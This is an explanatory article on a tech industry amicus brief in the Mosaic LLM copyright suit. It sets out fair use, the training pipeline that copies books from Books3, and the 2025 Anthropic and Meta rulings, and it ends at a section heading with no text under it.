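# The CCIA, NetChoice and A.I. Progress brief in the Mosaic AI training lawsuit

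## Fair use, summary judgment and friend-of-the-court briefs

On 27 August 2026 three American technology industry groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and A.I. Progress, submitted a joint brief in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a copyright suit in the federal district court in San Francisco. Five authors accuse MosaicML and its parent company Databricks of copying their books to train language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. The groups, which are not parties to the case but side with the companies, asked Judge Charles Breyer to hold that training a generative AI model on copyrighted works is fair use, a kind of copying that US law permits without the author's consent. As of 6 December 2026 Breyer had not ruled.

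### What copyright covers

US copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights, including the rights to copy and distribute it. These rights expire after a fixed time and cover only expression, meaning the author's choice and arrangement of words. Anyone may use the work's ideas, facts and style. For example, someone who writes a novel about a lighthouse keeper in love with a smuggler can stop others from reprinting it or closely reworking its scenes and dialogue, but can't stop them from writing a different novel about a keeper and a smuggler, reusing the dates of real shipwrecks, or imitating its short, dry sentences.

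A language model trained on that novel may learn facts, plot habits and a tone of voice, none of which the author owns. But to train the model, the developer copied the whole text word for word, and the author's right over copies applies even if nobody reads them. AI companies defend this copying as fair use.

### The four factors

Congress wrote fair use into statute in 1976, after judges had already applied it in many cases. Section 107 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, gives criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify, and it requires courts to consider four factors.

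1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts mostly ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. A critic who quotes a novel in order to attack it has a new purpose. A publisher who reprints a chapter in an anthology probably does not.
2. The nature of the copied work. A novel gets stronger protection than a parts catalogue, because far more of it is expression.
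3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was. Taking everything usually counts against the user, unless the purpose really requires the whole.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value. Lawyers call this market harm.

The statute sets no threshold for any of the factors. The House committee that reported on the 1976 bill wrote that no real definition of fair use had ever emerged and that each case "must be decided on its own facts". It also did not want to freeze the doctrine during rapid technological change. The statute does not specify whether AI training is fair use, so judges have to reason from the factors and from earlier cases about other technologies.

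Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than counting them as votes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) decided a similar suit by thirteen authors against Meta. In it, Judge Vince Chhabria explained that the factors overlap, that their importance varies from case to case, and that together they help answer a single question, whether the new use is likely to replace the original in the market and so weaken the incentive to create. He therefore gave the most weight to the fourth factor, the effect on the market, following a 1985 Supreme Court decision. CCIA and its partners rely on a 1994 Supreme Court passage, which says that the more transformative a use is, the less the other factors matter. Much of the Mosaic case depends on what a judge should do when transformativeness and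 market harm favor opposite outcomes.

A party can lose one of the fair use factors and still win. *Fair Use and AI Training*, a commentary by Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, compares Chhabria's ruling with one issued two days earlier by another judge of the same court. Both judges found that the second factor favoured the authors, since books are highly expressive, but still held that the training was fair use.

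Databricks and MosaicML bear the burden of proof because fair use is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove. Chhabria explained that the burden applies to the defence as a whole, not to each factor separately. Authors do not have to prove market harm, although a court may expect them to identify the markets they have in mind. A defendant with no favourable evidence about those markets will struggle to prove fair use.

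A company that lost the case would not necessarily have to stop training models. Often it would have to pay for a licence instead, and a court would force it to stop only if it could not or would not pay.

### Deciding the case without a trial

The three groups filed their brief at the summary judgment stage. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 56. Summary Judgment*, a court must rule without a trial if the party asking for the ruling shows that there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and that the law entitles it to win. American juries mainly exist to settle facts, as the online textbook Open Casebook explains, so a jury has nothing to decide if nobody disputes the facts.

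*The Summary Judgment Framework* (Gómez-Arostegui, 2025) defines a material fact as one that could affect the outcome. A disagreement about whether an engineer downloaded a dataset on a Monday or a Tuesday would rarely matter. But if the two sides disagree about whether the finished model can reproduce long passages of a novel, the answer could change the fourth factor, and a real conflict in the evidence on that point would have to go to a jury. The jury would settle only the fact, and the judge would decide the legal question of whether the facts amount to fair use.

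Both sides in a case can ask for summary judgment, in what lawyers call cross-motions. In the Meta case, the authors argued that the copying could not possibly be fair use, while Meta argued that it had to be. Both sides in the Mosaic case also moved for summary judgment on infringement and fair use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. Parties that file cross-motions may still dispute the facts. The judge considers each motion separately and draws reasonable inferences in favor of the side opposing it. Breyer can therefore grant one side's motion, or deny both and send the case to trial.

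The judge's decision has to rest on the parties' evidence. Chhabria thought AI-written books would probably often hurt the market for human-written ones, but still ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had offered no evidence that Meta's models would do this to their own books. Chhabria wrote that courts cannot decide cases on "general understandings".

### What an amicus brief can do

An amicus curiae, Latin for "friend of the court", is someone outside a case who wants to inform the judge. The law firm Hanson Bridgett cites case law under which an amicus does not have to be neutral, and the amici in the Mosaic case plainly are not. The technology groups filed in support of the companies, and three publishers' associations filed in support of the authors on the same day.

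The rules for federal civil cases do not specifically provide for amicus briefs, as another California federal court noted in an *Order on Motion to File an Amicus Curiae Brief*. Trial judges admit or refuse them at their discretion. Breyer set a procedure for this case on 22 June 2026, and the Association of American Publishers followed it in its *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026). The publishers asked for permission, attached the proposed brief as an exhibit, and declared that no party or party's lawyer had written or paid for any of it. CCIA's brief is also on the docket as an exhibit.

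Permission to file a friend-of-the-court brief is usually easy to get, but Breyer has refused it. In *Order Denying Motion to Participate as Amicus Curiae*, Breyer (2013) called the standard liberal and quoted an earlier decision that welcomed amici with unique information or perspective, but denied the motion because the case was already over. In *Order Denying Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief*, Breyer (2025) rejected a brief that largely repeated the parties' arguments. Trade groups can be refused too. When Airbnb sued San Francisco, another judge of the same court issued an *Order re Amicus Briefs* that excluded the Internet Association, an industry body, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

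A good amicus brief adds to the argument, for example by raising law that the parties overlooked or explaining what a ruling would do to an industry. It also gives the side it supports more pages. Breyer's *General Standing Order for Civil and Criminal Cases* (2025) limits each party to one summary judgment motion and each supporting memorandum to 25 pages, unless the judge allows more. The technology groups' 15 pages of argument let the companies' side develop points about the history and purpose of copyright that a party might have to fit into a paragraph.

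The brief cannot supply evidence missing from the case record. For example, CCIA and the other two groups write that educators use language models to develop teaching materials, but they cite nothing in the record for this. The claim is very likely true, and Breyer may treat it as background, but it is not testimony, and the authors had no chance to question a witness about it. The brief also isn't binding, so Breyer may adopt its reasoning, answer it or never mention it. Breyer has the same freedom with the two 2025 rulings that the groups urge the court to follow, since one district judge's decision does not bind another.

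### How training makes copies

Developers want books because they help a model handle long stretches of text. In the Meta case, one of the company's expert witnesses described them as "long but consistent," since a book keeps one style and structure over hundreds of pages, usually in good grammar. Chhabria contrasted books with text from the internet, which varies widely in quality.

The same court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup in a case involving the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest judicial account of what then happens to a book. The sequence is broadly similar for other developers, though the details differ, and the authors suing MosaicML say it took their works from a ready-made dataset. One sentence from the imaginary lighthouse novel can serve as an example: "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk."

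1. Download. An engineer fetches a collection of texts, and the novel arrives as one file among many thousands. The file on the company's disk is the first copy.
2. Storage. The company keeps the collection, and engineers choose from it the books they want for a particular model. Moving those into a training set creates a second, working copy. The stored file can outlive the training: Anthropic kept books that it had decided never to train on.
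3. Cleaning. In the raw file a page break may interrupt the sentence, so that it runs "The keeper lit 47 THE LIGHTHOUSE the lamp at dusk." Software removes the page number and the running title, discards duplicate books, and saves a cleaned copy.
4. Splitting into tokens. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Software cuts the sentence into "The", "keeper", "lit", "the", "lamp", "at", "dusk" and the full stop, and swaps each one for its number in a fixed dictionary, perhaps 12, 3051, 877, 5, 2940, 31, 6118, 2. This is a further copy. It looks like gibberish, but the same dictionary turns it back into the sentence.
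5. Prediction. The training program feeds the model the numbers for "The keeper lit the lamp at", and the model assigns a probability to every token in the dictionary as the possible next one. Say it gives "night" 10% and "dusk" 2%. The program does this for each position in each text, and has to load the tokens into the memory of its processors each time, which makes more copies. Anthropic admitted that even estimating the total number of copies would be impractical.
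6. Adjustment of weights. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. The program checks the prediction against the word the author actually wrote and makes a small correction to the weights. Whether this step leaves a copy behind is in dispute.

The correction in the last step is ordinary calculus. The program measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. For "dusk" at 2% that is −ln(0.02), or about 3.91. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

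new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

If the corrections bring "dusk" up to 3%, the error falls to about 3.51. Training on one sentence barely changes the model, but over trillions of tokens the corrections add up to a program that can write about lamps, dusk and many other subjects in sentences that appear in none of the books.

CCIA and its partners correctly describe the result as statistical parameters that no human can read. The weights could still contain a copy, because the string of numbers in step four is also unreadable, yet it contains the sentence. Whether they do depends on whether someone can get the text back out. In the Anthropic case, the authors contended that the models had memorised their books almost verbatim, and Alsup assumed this for the sake of the ruling without deciding it. Anthropic's public service filtered what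 the model produced, and the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy.

The earlier copies are not in doubt in the same way, and deleting them later does not undo them. The U.S. Copyright Office took the view in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) that discarding data after training does not change the infringement analysis, according to the law firm Cline Williams's summary, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The companies' defenders answer that this was intermediate copying, meaning that the developer copies a whole work only as a step towards a product that does not contain it.

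Judges have disagreed about whether to assess these copies one by one. Levi and colleagues explain that Alsup assessed each step separately, while Chhabria treated the download and the training as one process and judged the download by the purpose of the training. The choice can decide who wins. Under Alsup's approach, a company can succeed on training and still be liable for the files it downloaded and kept, as happened to Anthropic. Under Chhabria's, a transformative purpose in training also counts in favour of the download.

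## 2023 and 2024: the books in MosaicML's training data and the authors' lawsuit

MosaicML was a startup that helped other companies train their own AI models. It incorporated in 2020, according to Databricks' *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026). Customers supplied their data, MosaicML's platform ran the training across many graphics processors (GPUs), and the customers owned the finished models. MosaicML charged by the GPU-minute for training and by the thousand tokens for running models, according to a June 2023 post by its staff, now published as Databricks' *MPT-30B*. Beltran (2023) reported in *Databricks says it's buying MosaicML in a bid to 'democratize A.I.'* that the company had 62 employees and $64 million in venture funding. Its customers included Replit, a coding company, and the Allen Institute for AI.

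MosaicML also trained its own language models, the MPT series, and gave them away as advertising. *Introducing MPT-7B*, a May 2023 staff post that now belongs to Databricks, called the model "a demonstration", put the cost of training it at about $200,000 and invited readers to sign up for the same tools. The licence allowed commercial use, unlike that of LLaMA, the Meta model that MPT-7B was meant to match. Because MosaicML used the free models to win paying customers, it is hard to describe the copying as non-commercial.

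On 26 June 2023, four days after the release of MPT-30B, Databricks (2023) announced that it would buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion, citing more than 3.3 million downloads of MPT-7B. Databricks, a much larger company that sells software for storing and analysing data, paid in stock. The price came to roughly $21 million per MosaicML employee. Databricks reported on 19 July 2023 that it had completed the purchase. By then MosaicML had released the three models at the centre of the authors' original case.

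### How the books reached MosaicML

The books trace back to Bibliotik, a private tracker, which is a members-only site for exchanging files. The authors' lawyers call it a shadow library, a site that distributes copyrighted books without permission. In 2020, Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released a dataset called Books3, made from a copy of Bibliotik's contents. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, counted 196,640 books in it, about 101 gibibytes of text. The average file would hold roughly 90,000 words, the length of a full novel. Presser never fully disclosed how the books were collected and processed.

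EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, put all of Books3 into The Pile, a free collection of 22 text sources for training language models. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021, *The Pile*) included books partly to help models tell coherent stories. They set the mix so that a model would train on Books3 one and a half times in each pass over the collection, which brought its share to 12%.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the writers whose books were in Books3 had not consented to this use, and that the site hosting the dataset did not have the owners' permission to post it. They still believed that their own copying was fair use, because it was non-profit and transformative and because a model needs the full text to learn how distant passages relate. MosaicML could also argue that its copying was transformative and that its models needed the full text, but it could hardly claim that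 the copying was non-profit.

Books3 was next included in RedPajama. Meta had described LLaMA's training data in a technical report but had not released the data, and it allowed only non-commercial research with the model. Together AI, a startup, set out with academic partners to build an open equivalent that businesses could use. The RedPajama team included Books3 because Meta had listed it among LLaMA's sources. The first release came on 17 April 2023, the same day the developer Simon Willison (2023) posted about how to download it. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported in *RedPajama* that it contained 1.2 trillion tokens, including 26 billion in the books portion, RedPajama-Books.

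RedPajama-Books contained Books3 and PG-19, a set of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Judging by the sizes that Gao and colleagues reported for the two sets, Books3 would make up about 90% of the combined text. Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, a case summary by the authors' lawyers, therefore slightly overstates the overlap when it describes RedPajama-Books as simply a copy of Books3.

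According to the Saveri Law Firm, RedPajama-Books disappeared from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, in October 2023, after about six months online. A Hugging Face employee with the username polinaeterna deleted the link to the file and put up a notice about reported copyright infringement, in an edit titled *defunct book subset*. The removal didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. MosaicML had downloaded RedPajama in April and released MPT-7B on 5 May, 18 days after the dataset came out. Training took nine and a half of those days, so the company can't have spent much more than a week examining the data first.

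### The three models

MosaicML published a breakdown of its training data with each model. The figures below come from its documentation pages *MPT-7B*, *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023) and *mpt-30b*.

| | MPT-7B | MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+ | MPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 May 2023 | 5 May 2023 | 22 June 2023 |
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 29.95 billion |
| Training | 1 trillion tokens | MPT-7B's training, then 2,500 further steps | 1 trillion tokens, then 50 billion more |
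| From RedPajama-Books | 30 billion tokens (3%) | as MPT-7B | 30 billion tokens (3%) of the first trillion |
| Further training on Books3 | none listed | a filtered fiction subset | none listed |

The books portion held 26 billion tokens. MPT-7B and MPT-30B were each trained on 30 billion tokens from it, so each went through the books about 1.15 times. Most of the rest of the training data was web pages, with some computer code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

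The 3% figure may understate the role of books in training MPT-30B. MosaicML used the last 50 billion tokens of training to teach the model to handle longer inputs, and for part of that stage it selected only passages of at least 4,096 tokens, or around 3,000 words. Books contain many more passages of this length than ordinary web pages do, so the share of books probably rose, though the documentation page gives no figure for this stage.

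StoryWriter matters most to the authors. MosaicML made it by further training, or fine-tuning, MPT-7B on fiction from Books3 so that it could process and continue very long texts. Each training excerpt was about 65,000 tokens, nearly the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Texts that long are scarce on the web. In The Pile, the average web page is about 4 kibibytes, while the average Books3 book is 538 kibibytes. The fine-tuning took about two days on eight GPUs. If each GPU handled one excerpt per step, it used about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with the trillion used to train MPT-7B originally.

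MosaicML described StoryWriter as "designed to read and write fictional stories", which is roughly what a novelist does. This brings the copying much closer to the authors' own business. A model that summarises emails or writes code doesn't compete with a novel, and its developer can plausibly claim a new purpose for the books it learned from. MosaicML's description of StoryWriter helps the authors on two of the fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

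It doesn't settle either of them. MosaicML also wrote that it released StoryWriter to show how much text its models could take in, a technical purpose that no novel has. The sample it published was also too weak to worry many novelists. The staff fed the model the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, which has been out of copyright in the United States since 2021, and asked for an epilogue. In it, the narrator sorts through Gatsby's letters and finds that the last one, dated no later than January 1919, brought the news of Gatsby's death, although the novel is set in 1922. A model of this quality could still add to a flood of cheap fiction, but after Chhabria's ruling in the Meta case the authors would need evidence that it hurt sales of their own books.

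### The complaints of March and May 2024

The first suit, *O'Nan v. Databricks*, was filed on 8 March 2024. The second, *Makkai v. Databricks*, followed on 2 May, and the court consolidated them as *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. Both sides' lawyers described the claims in a joint letter of 15 May 2025, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World has posted. The companies called the two complaints "virtually identical".

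The five named plaintiffs, Stewart O'Nan, Rebecca Makkai, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Jason Reynolds, all write fiction. They also sued on behalf of a proposed class, a group of people with the same grievance whom they would represent if the judge agrees. The class would cover authors who own registered copyrights in books from the training data, and the plaintiffs' lawyers estimate that it includes tens of thousands of people or more. The plaintiffs want damages, an order against further infringement, and the destruction or other disposal of the infringing copies.

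The plaintiffs had little trouble connecting the books to the models because MosaicML had named RedPajama-Books in its posts as a source for MPT-7B and MPT-30B, and Books3 as the source for StoryWriter. Weber and colleagues complain that most developers of leading models reveal almost nothing about their training data. Developers might take the Mosaic case as a reason to continue withholding this information. The companies admitted in their 2026 answer that MosaicML downloaded both datasets and trained on them, so the dispute is mainly about whether the law allowed it.

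The two companies originally faced different claims.

- Against MosaicML the authors claimed direct infringement: it copied their books without permission when it trained the MPT models.
- Against Databricks they claimed only vicarious infringement. This makes a company liable for someone else's copying if it had the right and ability to control the copying and profited from it. American courts developed the rule partly for dance-hall owners whose hired bands played songs without a licence.

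The claim against Databricks was difficult to support because Databricks did not own MosaicML in May and June 2023, and a company can't easily control what another firm does before buying it. The authors therefore alleged that MosaicML kept copying their books after the purchase. They had much less public evidence for this than for the training of the MPT models, but the allegation became the basis for an argument about a newer product.

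### The 2025 dispute over DBRX

On 27 March 2024, 19 days after the first complaint, Databricks announced DBRX, a family of language models trained on 12 trillion tokens. This time it did not publish a list of sources. A reporter asked Naveen Rao, MosaicML's former chief executive and by then a Databricks vice president, whether the data included copyrighted works. He did not answer directly and spoke of "open data sets that the community knows".

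During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material, the authors asked for documents about DBRX. The companies refused, and in May 2025 the two sides took the dispute to Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros.

The authors pointed out that they had accused MosaicML of continuing to copy books for training, and had not limited that accusation to the MPT models. The same research team had worked on DBRX, which Databricks had described as the result of years of work that included MPT. The authors also argued that they could not be blamed for knowing so little about the training data when the companies were keeping it secret.

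The companies replied that the case was about one dataset, Books3, and one set of models. The complaints did not mention DBRX, even though the authors filed the second one five weeks after its release. Databricks had trained DBRX, and nobody had accused Databricks of direct infringement. The companies had also stated in formal discovery responses that they did not use Books3 or RedPajama-Books to train DBRX. They said they had already handed over more than 40 terabytes of data about the MPT models, and that a party must have a claim before it can demand documents to support that claim.

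The authors cited orders in the suits against Meta and OpenAI that, by their account, allowed discovery about newer models. The companies cited a New York case in which some of the authors' lawyers had twice sought material on models outside their complaint and lost.

MosaicML's own figures contradict the authors' argument that the company could not find a trillion tokens for MPT-30B without turning to pirated books, and that Databricks must have faced the same shortage when it needed 12 trillion. MosaicML's two largest web sources held about 3.3 trillion tokens between them, and it used 420 billion of those. It could have replaced the 30 billion tokens of books with web text many times over, so it presumably used books because they were good training material. That doesn't help the companies much, since it suggests that the books had a value web pages could not supply.

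The authors had a stronger argument about the companies' denial. Even if DBRX did not use Books3 or RedPajama-Books, as the companies said, it could have used pirated books from somewhere else, and the authors said those were only two of many datasets. The companies answered that the complaints alleged copying only from Books3. They had the better argument about the complaints' wording, because the authors had mentioned other shadow libraries without alleging that MosaicML used them. The authors could fix that only by rewriting their complaint, and in January 2026 the court let them do so and add a claim of direct infringement over DBRX.

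## June 2025: two judges rule that training on books was fair use

In June 2025, two of Judge Breyer's colleagues on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California each ruled that an AI company's training on books without permission was fair use. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June. Anthropic and Meta had both trained on Books3, among other sources, so the rulings concern some of the same files that MosaicML used. The technology groups later asked Breyer to follow both decisions.

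### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 over nine of their books. Anthropic develops the Claude language models. It first released Claude in March 2023, and by the time of the ruling the models were earning it more than $1 billion a year.

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. Some came from Books3, but most came from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger shadow library. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, many of them second-hand, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages. It kept all the books in a permanent company library, and engineers picked different selections from it to train different models.

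Anthropic asked for summary judgment before Alsup had decided whether the three writers could represent a class. The writers filed no motion, so he had to resolve disputed evidence in their favour. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had picked their books for the quality of the writing and that it could have trained Claude without them, at greater expense. He also assumed that the models had memorised the books and that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, so a later plaintiff can't get round his reasoning just by proving those facts more thoroughly. The plaintiff would need something missing from the Anthropic case, such as evidence that a model had given users passages from the books.

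### Kadrey v. Meta

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman, Junot Díaz and ten other writers, most of them known for fiction, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books, from Books3 and from shadow libraries including LibGen and Anna's Archive. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences from publishers, it decided to train on the LibGen books. Like MosaicML, Meta gave its models away, but it expected generative AI to bring in $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years.

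In the case before Chhabria, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training data and never got more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert could get 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to reproducing its training data. That expert conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read them.

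Breyer will need similar evidence about the MPT models. Alsup relied partly on Anthropic's filtering software, but MosaicML published its models' weights, so people can run them on their own machines without any filter.

### Findings on the four factors

Because Alsup assessed Anthropic's copies separately, his ruling contains three sets of findings to Chhabria's one.

| | Anthropic: training copies | Anthropic: scanned print books | Anthropic: pirated library | Meta: downloads and training |
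|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against | For |
| 2. Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| 3. Amount taken | For | For | Against | For |
| 4. Market harm | For | Neutral | Against | For, on the evidence |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

Both judges found training highly transformative, but they disagreed about what it resembles. The writers suing Anthropic compared training to teaching a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to refuse permission. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that readers may have to pay to get a book, but shouldn't have to pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

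In the Meta case, law professors supporting the authors also compared training to human reading. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model learns by predicting words billions or trillions of times, and anyone can then use it to create something. He found Meta's use transformative because Llama can do many things that have little to do with reading a book, such as translating text or editing an email. Several of the authors had testified that they used language models themselves, for example to find recipes or get tax advice.

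In a footnote, Chhabria added a qualification that could matter to MosaicML. He wrote that training could be less transformative if the developer designed the model to produce works that compete with the originals, though it would probably still be somewhat transformative. Llama was a general-purpose model, while MosaicML built StoryWriter for fiction, which makes it closer to the kind of model he described.

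The second factor favoured the authors in both cases but carried little weight. Meta argued that it should win this factor because its models had learned only functional information from the books, such as statistics about word order and grammar. Chhabria answered that word order, word choice and grammar are how people express their ideas.

On the third factor, both judges accepted that the companies had copied whole books, then asked whether that was reasonable for the purpose. Alsup noted that a model needs billions of words, and that Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of books even if most of the training text had come from elsewhere. Chhabria reasoned that a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. Neither judge saw evidence that the public could get the books from the models, so copying the full text did not create a substitute for buying them.

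The judges agreed that authors cannot count lost fees for AI training licences as market harm, but they disagreed about competition from new, non-infringing books. Alsup held that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria thought it could, under a theory called market dilution, in which a model can harm authors by enabling a flood of competing works even if none of them copies a protected passage.

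Meta still won the fourth factor because the authors had barely argued this theory. They left it out of their complaint and their own summary judgment motion. One of their experts briefly discussed articles about AI-written books on Amazon, but the authors did not show that Llama could write such books, or that readers would buy them instead of the authors' own. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3.

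Alsup also approved Anthropic's scanning of print books, because it had bought each book and destroyed the paper copy, leaving it with the same number of copies in a more convenient format. He rejected the pirated library because Anthropic had taken books it could have bought and kept them for whatever use might arise. Chhabria, by contrast, did not treat the pirated source of Meta's books as a separate reason to find infringement.

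*Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, by Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, identifies market dilution and pirated sources as the two points on which the judges disagreed. Alsup's view of competition helps AI companies and his view of pirated libraries hurts them, while Chhabria's views do the reverse. Breyer could combine the views that favour MosaicML, or those that favour the authors.

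### What each ruling covers

Alsup granted Anthropic summary judgment on the training and the scanning. He denied it for the pirated library and ordered a trial on those copies and the resulting damages. He did not decide whether engineers could copy books from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about what the engineers did. He also wrote that the authors could bring a new case if Claude ever gave users infringing text.

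Anthropic trained on scanned books and on selections from its pirated collections, and Alsup approved the training without distinguishing between them. Mondaq's *District court refuses to certify fair use decision for early appellate review* presents this as a ruling about training on lawfully obtained material. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI* describes it as a ruling about training on pirated books, which is closer to the order. Alsup's approval of both helps MosaicML, which trained on Books3, but plaintiffs could still challenge the company's original download.

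Chhabria's ruling covers only the thirteen authors. Meta had proposed that he decide their individual claims before considering a class action, which gave Meta a chance at an early win but left every other author free to sue. Two days after the ruling, Chhabria (2025) relied on its fair use finding to reject a separate claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, reasoning that a company whose use is fair does not intend to assist an infringement.

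The authors' claim that Meta had distributed their books to others continued. Meta had used torrenting, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file may also upload pieces of it to others. In 2026 the authors added a claim that Meta had contributed to infringement by other users and by the pirate sites (Kadrey plaintiffs and Meta, *Joint Case Management Statement*, 2026).

### How far the rulings support the technology groups

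CCIA, A.I. Progress and NetChoice tell Breyer in their *Brief of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, A.I. Progress, Inc* (2026) that two federal courts have considered whether training a generative AI model on copyrighted material is fair use "and reached the same conclusion: It is." That is accurate about who won and about transformative use, but misleading about Chhabria's view of AI training in general.

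Chhabria began by asking whether it is illegal to train a model on copyrighted works without permission or payment, and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes." He said his ruling "does not stand for the proposition" that Meta had trained its models lawfully, and established only that these authors had made the wrong arguments and had not gathered evidence for the right one.

CCIA, A.I. Progress and NetChoice acknowledge the disagreement later in the brief, where they call Chhabria's discussion of market dilution dicta, meaning remarks that a judge did not need in order to reach the result. This is a reasonable argument, since Meta would have won without those remarks. But if Breyer disregards them, the ruling on market harm amounts to little more than a finding that thirteen authors lacked evidence. That finding would not settle how he should rule on five different authors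 with evidence of their own.

The groups also describe training as "non-expressive" copying, which is hard to reconcile with Chhabria's finding that Meta's models learned from the authors' expression. He agreed with the groups that the use was transformative, but not because the models ignored the books' creative parts.

Alsup's ruling gives the groups firmer support, though they misapply one quotation from it. They write that he found Anthropic's use of books "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes," but he wrote this about the technology. A technology can transform society even if some of the copying used to build it isn't fair use. The error changes little here, because Alsup also called the use "quintessentially transformative."

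The count of two courts also depends on limiting it to "generative" AI. Earlier in 2025, a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The case concerned an AI tool that searched for court opinions and competed with the system it was trained on. Alsup distinguished the case because Ross's tool did not write new text. The technology groups do not cite the decision, though White & Case, which represents Ross in its appeal, treats it as one of three main rulings on AI training.

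None of these decisions binds Breyer, who has to follow the Supreme Court and the regional court of appeals but not other district judges, even those of his own court. Chhabria had read Alsup's order when he wrote his own, and he rejected as "inapt" its comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Breyer will probably take both rulings seriously because they address similar facts under the same law, but he does not need a special reason to depart from either.

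### The requests for an early appeal

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reviews decisions by California's federal trial courts and could settle the disagreement. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. A trial judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling question of law if there are substantial grounds for disagreement and the answer could help end the case sooner. The court of appeals must also agree to hear the appeal.

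In July 2025, Anthropic asked Alsup for permission to file an interlocutory appeal, pointing to the conflict with Chhabria's ruling, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup’s Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal of Fair Use* (2025). Mondaq reports that Alsup refused. Anthropic later settled the case.

The Kadrey authors made their own request on 8 June 2026, asking Judge Chhabria to certify a question for interlocutory appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The proposed question, set out in a joint statement with Meta, was whether a company's later use of books in AI training makes it fair to download them from a shadow library. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) reports that the authors did not seek review of his finding that they lacked evidence of market dilution, but reserved the right to appeal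 it later. Focusing on the download made sense because they could cite a direct conflict between two judges on that issue and did not need the sales evidence they had failed to produce.

Meta opposed the request on 22 June, arguing that the case did not present a novel legal question that called for review, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Chhabria denied the request on 8 July in an order that appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He called the issue difficult and wrote that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point," but he expected a final judgment in at least one of the Meta cases soon. The Ninth Circuit could then consider the download question and the other disputes about training as part of a "tidy package."

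In 2025 Chhabria wrote that the authors were wrong if they meant to treat the downloading as completely separate from the training. He did not withdraw that view, but he now seems less certain of it, so his ruling gives MosaicML less support in defending its download of Books3.

The Ninth Circuit is unlikely to rule on these questions before Breyer does. As of April 2026, Chhabria had scheduled a hearing on the remaining Kadrey claims for 25 February 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. He set the trial in a related case against Meta for 24 May 2027, as reported in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria sets scheduling order and May 24, 2027 trial date* (2026). Both dates are months after 30 October 2026, the date originally set for Breyer's hearing in the Mosaic case.

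## January to August 2026: the Mosaic case reaches summary judgment

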